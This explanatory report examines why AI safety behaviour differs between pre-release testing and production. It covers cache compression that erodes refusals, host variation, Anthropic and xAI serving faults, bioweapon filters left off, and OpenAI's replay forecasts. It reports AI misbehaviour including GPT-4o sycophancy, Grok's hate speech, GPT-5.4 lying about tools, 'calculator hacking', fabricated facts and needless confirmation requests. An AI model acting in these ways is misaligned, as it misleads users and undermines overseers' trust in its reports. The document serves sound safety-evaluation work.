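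None of these compressed copies is a commercial frontier system, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results even to models with 13 billion parameters. Larger models may tolerate rounding errors better. Training a model to run at low precision may avoid the problem altogether, but Kaya's study didn't cover models trained this way. A developer can also run its safety tests on the compressed version it plans to release, and its production filters may block some of the extra harmful replies. The small-model results show that compression can change refusals while quality stays steady, but they don't give a rate for any frontier product.

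### Compressing the cache

As a model processes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, this key-value cache takes up most of the memory. Operators can quantize the cache without quantizing the weights.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured how compressing the KV cache affects refusals in eleven open models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They kept the weights at 16 bits and counted how many of each model's original refusals turned into compliance. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose by only 3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.8%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen drastically at 6 bits, so a quality check would have caught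 the problem. These percentages leave out responses that changed from compliance to refusal, so they can overstate the net change.

Most of these experiments simulated the compression, but Xu and colleagues also tested the Qwen model with vLLM's 8-bit floating-point cache, which they describe as a standard production setting. The model lost 7.1% of its refusals with the more precise of two 8-bit formats and 30.3% with the other. In the simulation, it had lost only 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit values. An evaluator who knows only that a host uses an "8-bit cache" therefore can't tell which of these results to expect.

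Xu and colleagues' explanation resembles the example of the weight of 1.4. A few positions in the key and value vectors hold very large numbers. If they share a scale with the rest, the smaller numbers lose most of their detail, and in some models those smaller numbers carry the information that triggers a refusal. Giving each group of 64 positions its own scale cut the loss in Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache from 92.0% to 2.7%. This barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, but keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss from 90.3% to 1.9%.

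Larger models can still lose refusals when their cache is compressed. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while the 7-billion-parameter model lost some. But a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters lost 98.4% of its refusals with a 2-bit cache.

Another way to save memory is eviction, which discards the stored entries for some tokens. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of harmless filler. They then discarded about 70% of the cache, keeping the entries for the first four tokens and the most recent ones. The refusal rate measured by matching typical refusal phrases fell from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a trained classifier put it at 99.0% before and 99.5% after. Where the two methods disagreed, a human reader agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases.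 The model was still refusing, but in less standard words, so a wording-based screen like Kadadekar's could raise a false alarm.

On a different set of harmful prompts, however, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5% with eviction. Which tokens the software keeps also matters. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes a rule that favours tokens linked to refusal. Under one compression method, the rule cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 68% to 13%, with a small loss on long-text tasks.

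Without the filler, the phrase count in Chen and colleagues' main experiment did not change. Most safety benchmarks consist of short prompts, so a staging test could run on the same software as production and still never trigger the eviction that happens in long conversations.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. With strict checking at temperature 0, a badly behaved draft model shouldn't be able to influence the answer, because the large model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself.

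*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares replies generated with and without a draft model in vLLM, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters. Under strict checking, 2,592 of 2,859 replies were identical, and the safety label changed for only 10 of the other 267. Kadadekar attributes the differences in text to the order in which numbers are added. In a harder test, Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers, and all 4,006 replies were identical to those from an ordinary draft model.

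These results are good evidence against a large effect, but the tests on each pair of models could detect only changes of about 7 to 8 points or more. Kadadekar ran a 70-billion-parameter model only with a draft model, so that run can't show whether speculative decoding changed anything. All the tests used temperature 0. At higher temperatures, strict checking still preserves the large model's probabilities in theory, but some systems save time by using looser rules that accept more of the draft's tokens. Kadadekar did not test those conditions, where a draft model would be most likely to change behaviour.

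### One model, many hosts

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which choose the precision, cache settings and software. Two hosts can offer a model under the same name but run it quite differently.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a statistical test for whether a host's model behaves like the original. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, then checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly come from the same distribution. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security in hosted AI, a mid-2024 audit of four Llama models at nine providers found that 11 of 31 endpoints differed from Meta's released weights. The test doesn't show what caused a difference or whether it made the model more or less safe.

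Later audits found similar differences. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared six third-party routes to a model with the official one. Replies from all six differed from the official service's on a set of 12 test prompts, while a second sample from the official service matched the first. The route labelled 8-bit had the smallest estimated difference, so compression may not be the main cause, although the other hosts could be using low precision without saying so. *KBF* (2026) checked whether relay platforms, which resell access to models, supplied the model they advertised. It flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, but 10 of the 12 were for two expensive Claude models. Among the open-weight models, GLM-4.7 failed on two of five platforms and DeepSeek-V3.2 on none. Neither audit tested safety.

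Differences between hosts often have ordinary causes. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports a "widespread" difference between Moonshot's own service and third-party hosts. How a conversation is formatted can matter too. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends particular versions of Kimi K2's chat template, the text pattern that marks who is speaking, because tool calls were less reliable with older versions.

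Moonshot publishes a test suite so that users can check a host themselves. The original version, the K2 Vendor Verifier, concentrated on tool calls. It sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and compares the tool calls and the reasons for stopping with those from the official service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. The newer Kimi Vendor Verifier adds tests of sampling settings, vision, long maths solutions and coding. Moonshot uses the long solutions because they expose cache errors and damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. None of the tests checks whether the model refuses harmful requests.

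*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) looked more broadly at hosted open-weight models in late 2025. The same model varied between hosts in speed, maximum context length and how errors were returned. The researchers work for a company that measures hosts and routes requests between them, so the company has a commercial interest in such differences. They did not measure safety or whether the answers were equivalent.

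*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did measure safety, but at unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It compared jailbreak test results from three resellers with those from the official services. Some harmfulness scores were lower than the official score, while others were almost twice as high. However, 11 of the 24 endpoints also failed a test of the model's identity. A reseller that swaps in another model will produce different safety results, so these scores are weak evidence of how safety varies between honest hosts running the same weights.

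No published audit appears to have sent harmful requests to one open-weight model at several ordinary hosts and compared the refusal rates. Moonshot's verifier already sends fixed prompts to each host and compares the replies with an official baseline, so extending it to run such an audit, with a few hundred harmful requests and several replies to each, would take little work.

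## Routing, prompt and product changes that pre-release tests missed

A model's behaviour can also change when its host and weights stay the same, because developers keep changing the router, the sampling code and the system prompt after the safety tests end. The most detailed public accounts of faults caused by such changes are two Anthropic postmortems, on faults in 2025 and 2026. Both describe a loss of quality, such as broken code and forgetful answers. Anthropic did not report a change in refusals or any other safety behaviour in either case.

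### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults.

One was in the router. From 5 August, the router sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 1 million tokens. These servers gave worse answers. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread load across servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

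The share also depended on where a customer bought access. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, on Google's. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced another fault when it deployed a bad configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English reply might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected two Opus models for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week, but it did not affect customers on other companies' clouds.

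The last fault began with an earlier repair. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, because steps of the calculation that ran at different precision could give different top tokens. They added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

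But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most likely tokens quickly and tolerates small errors among the less likely ones. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Anthropic now uses an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

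### Why evaluations and canaries missed them

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program and Claude uses the error message to fix it, a benchmark that checks only the finished program counts a success, even though a user would notice the delay and the odd mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which chance variation can hide a small drop in quality.

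A staging test could easily have missed all three faults. A test that sent requests directly to a chosen server would have bypassed the faulty router. If it ran on NVIDIA chips, it could not have revealed the TPU configuration fault. Even on the right chips, it would have needed the right batch size to trigger the top-k fault, and turning on debugging tools to investigate might have made that fault disappear.

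Canary releases have a different weakness because they compare one change with the existing service. The load-balancing change of 29 August made an older routing mistake more common. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change that looked routine. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read.

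### How an overall rate hides a faulty group of servers

The routing fault affected a small share of traffic, and this alone can make a serious problem almost invisible in an overall average. If a share *f* of requests goes to faulty servers, the overall unsafe rate is:

overall rate = (1 − f) × rate on healthy servers + f × rate on faulty servers

Suppose healthy servers give an unsafe reply to 1% of some set of requests and the fault doubles this to 2%. These rates are invented, but the shares of traffic below are Anthropic's. The last column gives the number of replies an evaluator would need from the affected service, and the same number from a healthy one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

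| Replies measured | Unsafe rate | Replies needed from each service |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% on faulty servers | 1.008% | About 24 million |
| All traffic, with 16% on faulty servers | 1.16% | About 65,000 |
| Faulty servers only | 2% | About 2,300 |

A developer who records which server group answered each request can use the comparison in the bottom row. With only 0.8% of traffic affected, the faulty group would produce 2,300 replies in about 290,000 requests. Without those records, the developer would need tens of millions of replies to detect the same fault. Comparing many server groups will produce some false alarms, so the developer would need a stricter threshold, but would still need far fewer replies than without the records.

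Sticky routing makes the overall rate a poor guide to individual users' risk. If each reply is independent, a user who receives 100 replies to such requests from healthy servers has a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. A user whose session stays on the faulty servers has an 87% chance. The overall rate of 1.008% is close to the first user's risk per reply, but only about half the second user's.

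### Faults in the product around the model

Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026, but this time the servers running the model were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. None of the changes affected the API, so an outside evaluator testing the same models through the API would have missed all three.

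On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. It did so because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. The tests had therefore detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

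The next change came on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it edited a file or ran a command. To make it cheaper to resume old sessions, engineers wrote an update to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the update delete reasoning again on every later turn. Claude could still see its edits but kept losing its reasons for them. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

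The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on the server and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It now plans to have more staff use the exact public build instead of the version it uses to test new features.

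On 16 April, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the model less wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this figure. One drop among many evaluations could be partly chance, although its appearance in two models makes that less likely.

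A product fault can affect mainly one version of a chatbot. In another failure of quality, xAI's Grok produced gibberish in August 2026, mainly on its Grok Lite web platform, according to OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an AI-written incident summary.

### How far the quality failures apply to safety

Harmful requests pass through the same routers, sampling code and system prompts as ordinary ones, so similar faults could plausibly change refusals, but the direction of the change is hard to guess. In the earlier example, a refusal token has a 97% probability and a compliance token has 3%. If the top-k fault dropped the refusal token, the model would comply. But a real model usually has several ways to begin a refusal, and losing one might only change the wording. Corrupted text could also make the model's harmful instructions useless.

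The effect of the Claude Code changes on safety is just as unclear. With less reasoning, a model might overlook a reason to refuse, but it might also be less able to find a forbidden shortcut. The cache bug deleted the model's reasoning and left the user's messages, so an agent could still read an instruction such as "don't touch the live database" but might have lost its own conclusion that a particular command would do so. Refusal rates measured with and without each fault would settle these questions, but Anthropic has published none.

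In both episodes, user complaints led Anthropic to the faults. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and receives them has less reason to complain than a programmer who gets broken code. A fault that weakened refusals in private conversations could therefore last longer than one that damaged code, even if both affected the same share of traffic.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok also replies publicly to posts on the social network X, where other users can see its failures. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that this lasted a few hours. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt that instructed it to give a specific answer on a political topic.

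xAI admitted that the change that made Grok keep talking about "white genocide" had bypassed its usual review, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). A pre-release test can't catch a change that skips the release process. xAI promised to tighten its checks, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team and publish its system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had already blamed an unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

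A worse failure followed in July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI says it normally tests a new model by itself and then tests the assembled bot, including its system prompt. Those tests can't cover instructions that other code adds afterwards.

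xAI's engineers experimented with the added instructions and blamed three lines. These told Grok not to worry about offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. In a thread full of hate speech, reflecting the tone meant producing more of it. A polite test question might have received a polite answer even with the faulty instructions in place. To find the problem before users did, an evaluator would have needed both the exact production prompt and some hostile threads. This is a practical example of a serving gap whose size depends on the inputs.

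xAI's account may be incomplete. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) notes that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed that directive on the Tuesday of the incident. Two changes with similar wording had reached the bot within days of each other, and the only public evidence for blaming one of them comes from xAI's own experiments. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the company's explanation flimsy and says the deeper cause is Musk's efforts to give the model his own politics.

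In both explanations the prompt plays a large role, but the model's weights mattered too. Patrick Hall, a lecturer in data ethics interviewed by NPR, noted that developers first train such models on unfiltered online text, and said the changes to Grok appeared to have made it more likely to reproduce toxic content. The same prompt lines might have affected a different model less. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, changed the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol much more than that of Astra.

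New York Times reporters found independent evidence that Grok's answers depend on its system prompt. They put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using system prompts from different dates. With the prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, but with a July prompt it gave an answer, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The reporters measured political slant and did not test for hate speech. Any outside evaluator can use their method when a company publishes its complete prompts. If separate code added the instructions in July, as xAI says, a tester who copied only the published prompt would have missed them.

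The incident then led to bad answers from the newer Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). Tests run before the incident could not have produced this answer, because the meme did not yet exist. xAI edited the system prompt again to tell Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

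Because prompts change this often, a developer needs a rule for when to repeat its safety tests. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it "may" run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points. Anthropic made a stricter promise after the Claude Code faults, though only for that product. It says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

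### Safety filters that did not run

The most direct safety failure in this group lasted 11 months, until April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, but the models' replies did not change. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. These figures come from a risk report by Anthropic, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

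Testing the filter more carefully before release would not have helped, because the filter never received this traffic. Even a small gap in coverage can greatly increase the number of missed requests. If a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it inspects, and a flag exempts 0.8% of all requests from inspection, the share of dangerous requests that get through rises from 1% to about 1.8%. In the example of the faulty servers, the same 0.8% of traffic raised the unsafe rate only to 1.008%. That increase was smaller because a faulty server fails only slightly more often than a healthy one, whereas the filter catches none of the dangerous requests that skip it.

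This calculation also assumes that dangerous requests are spread evenly over the traffic, but someone who wanted to avoid the filter could have looked for the exempt route. Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 they could probably have found a job with one of its vendors.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent on these platforms, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate attempts to test the models' limits. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognized dangerous conversations.

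According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its previous risk report, and it now thinks other unknown gaps of this kind are more likely than it had believed. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### When the model itself has changed

In April 2025, users again found a problem that testing had failed to stop, this time in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI regards this as a possible safety concern, especially for mental health, but did not publish how often the behaviour occurred.

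In this case, the weights had changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update involved new training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new snapshot generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025) considers this the biggest mistake, because the company trusted its automated evaluations and A/B tests over people who had noticed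 something wrong.

The same evaluations would have missed this problem on production servers too, because they didn't measure the behaviour that had changed. A good sycophancy test in staging might have caught it. By contrast, a staging test that bypassed the router could have missed the Claude routing fault, however well the test measured quality.

The system prompt and memory still affected how sycophantic GPT-4o was in practice. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, and it says the change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous snapshot, which took about 24 hours. During the rollback, a test of the new snapshot without the revised prompt would have overstated the problem for users who had that prompt. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that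 this was widespread. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory can't detect such cases.

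## Forecasting production behaviour by replaying past conversations

OpenAI approved its sycophantic GPT-4o update using evaluations that didn't measure sycophancy. Deployment simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026, depends less on guessing what to test. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and measures how often something goes wrong. It uses that frequency to forecast the rate in production, and can check the forecast after release.

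Replaying past conversations has predicted several large changes that OpenAI's usual tests missed. But for GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers committed to their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one.

### How a replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
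2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment built to resemble production.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the graders, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

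Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a tax form, and the fourth is sampled for replay. GPT-5.4 then receives the user's first four messages and GPT-5.2's first three replies, and writes a new fourth reply. The replay stops there, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

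The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of four models, which reason before they answer. There were about 200,000 conversations each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Each forecast needs an earlier model's conversations, so four releases allow three sets of forecasts.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation. For the misaligned behaviours, it also had access to the model's private reasoning.

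### Measuring the error of a forecast

If the forecast rate is r₁ and the observed rate is r₂, the error is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

error = max(r₁ / r₂, r₂ / r₁)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 if the observed rate is 20, and also if it is 5. The measure therefore treats underestimates and overestimates alike, although underestimates are more dangerous when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers count *K* bad replies out of *N* as a rate of (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1), so no bad replies in 200,000 becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

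The researchers compared the method with two simpler forecasts. The first assumes that each behaviour will occur at the same rate as with the previous model. The second uses results on OpenAI's challenging prompts, a test set of past failures. To convert a test result into a production rate, the researchers plotted three earlier models' test results against their production rates on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line for each kind of content, and read off the value for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so the second forecast is a weak baseline for predicting exact rates. It also covers only nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content.

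### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may care more about whether a behaviour will become more common than about its exact rate. Predictions from both deployment simulation and the challenging prompts are available for 27 cases, covering nine kinds of content in each of three releases. In 13 of these cases, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. According to Williams and colleagues, the simulation's predicted direction was correct in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts' in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation's was correct in 20 and the prompts' in 16.

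The method's best-known result is 12 out of 13, or 92%. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute it to "our GPT-5.4 study", but the table in their paper combines all three releases, and only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. They worked out the other nine when those models' production rates already existed.

Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison shows that a test every model passes can't predict changes, but it is much weaker evidence against challenging prompts that models still sometimes fail.

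### Predicting the rate

The simulation forecast 20 rates for each of three releases. The 60 forecasts correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because rates vary far more between behaviours than between successive models. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in only 2. Any forecast that puts the first rate roughly 100 times as high as the second will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and both methods have a median error of about 1.5.

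The averages hide large differences between behaviours. The table shows eight of the 20, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
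| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation was most accurate for lying about tools, where it predicted almost exactly that the rate would triple. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a fall to about a sixth of GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. Forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content and too high for two.

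### Why the overall comparison failed

For their formal test, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of bad replies. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which does not support the claim that the simulation is more accurate.

This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. If the true rate is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the penalty per reply is approximately

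q × ln(q / p) − (q − p)

For fabricated facts, *q* is 322.3 and *p* is 127.2 per 100,000, which gives a penalty of about 104 per 100,000 replies. For extremism, *q* is 4.6 and *p* is 1.3, and the penalty is about 2.5. The error on extremism is larger as a ratio, but its penalty is about one-fortieth the size. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, although not necessarily by a significant margin. A developer who cares most about rare and severe behaviours would need a score that weights them by harm.

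Williams and colleagues explain the result by noting that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that their replay has a constant bias, which matters most when a rate changes little. The simulation had the smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for three of the other nine.

However, sorting the behaviours this way favours the simulation. The researchers put a behaviour in the first group only if a forecast of no change would have an error of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will belong to that group. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports the 92% success rate but not that the simulation failed to beat the previous model's rates, which is at least as important for anyone deciding whether to rely on the forecasts.

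### Which forecasts came first

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, then revised them after the release. The table shows the p-values at each stage. A lower p-value is stronger evidence that the simulation was more accurate.

| Stage | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, registered on 6 March 2026 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
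| New forecasts from an improved replay, registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| The April forecasts after corrections to the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

No one on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the April forecasts were blind, but they were not made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes that had both favoured their method. A programming error had made the estimates from the challenging prompts less accurate, and the team had copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

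Williams and colleagues were right to correct the mistakes, and they report the whole history. But the apparent advantage over the challenging prompts rests on an analysis they changed after seeing the results, and they say themselves that it should not count as confirmatory. Neither comparison was significant with the original forecasts. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and doesn't mention the April update.

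The date of the original forecasts is slightly unclear. According to the paper, the researchers registered them before the release of GPT-5.4, but the model's system card is dated 5 March. This may only be a time zone difference, and it hardly matters because the researchers took their production sample from 12 to 26 March.

The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts also depends on a few kinds of content, with sexual content, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing accounting for 97% of the total difference in score. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, close to the observed rate of 11.4. A developer who relies on a perfect test score can therefore badly underestimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

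### Separating the environment from the inputs

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could replay the model on its own conversations. The model and the inputs were now the same as in production, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay environment. This difference is the serving gap, expressed as a ratio. They could then compare this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to find the error that came from the inputs. The two ratios multiply to give the whole forecast error:

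observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / forecast)

The first ratio on the right is the effect of the environment, and the second is the effect of the inputs. The second includes both changes in what users ask for and an effect of the method. In the original replay, GPT-5.2 had written all the earlier replies in the conversation, and a model may continue another model's conversation differently from its own.

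The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8.

This is unusually direct evidence of a serving gap in a commercial frontier model. A misaligned behaviour was at least eight times as common in production as in OpenAI's imitation of production, even though the snapshot, conversations and graders were the same.

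The researchers suspect that the main cause was their sampling pipeline, the software that generated the replies, which differed from the one in production. They say they have since fixed this. However, the test compared two whole environments, so it can't separate the effect of the sampling pipeline from that of unrealistic tools. Unrealistic tools are also a plausible cause because calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool. If the tool behaved differently in the replay, the model might have had less reason or opportunity to misuse it. To separate the causes, the researchers would have to rerun the replay with only the sampling pipeline changed.

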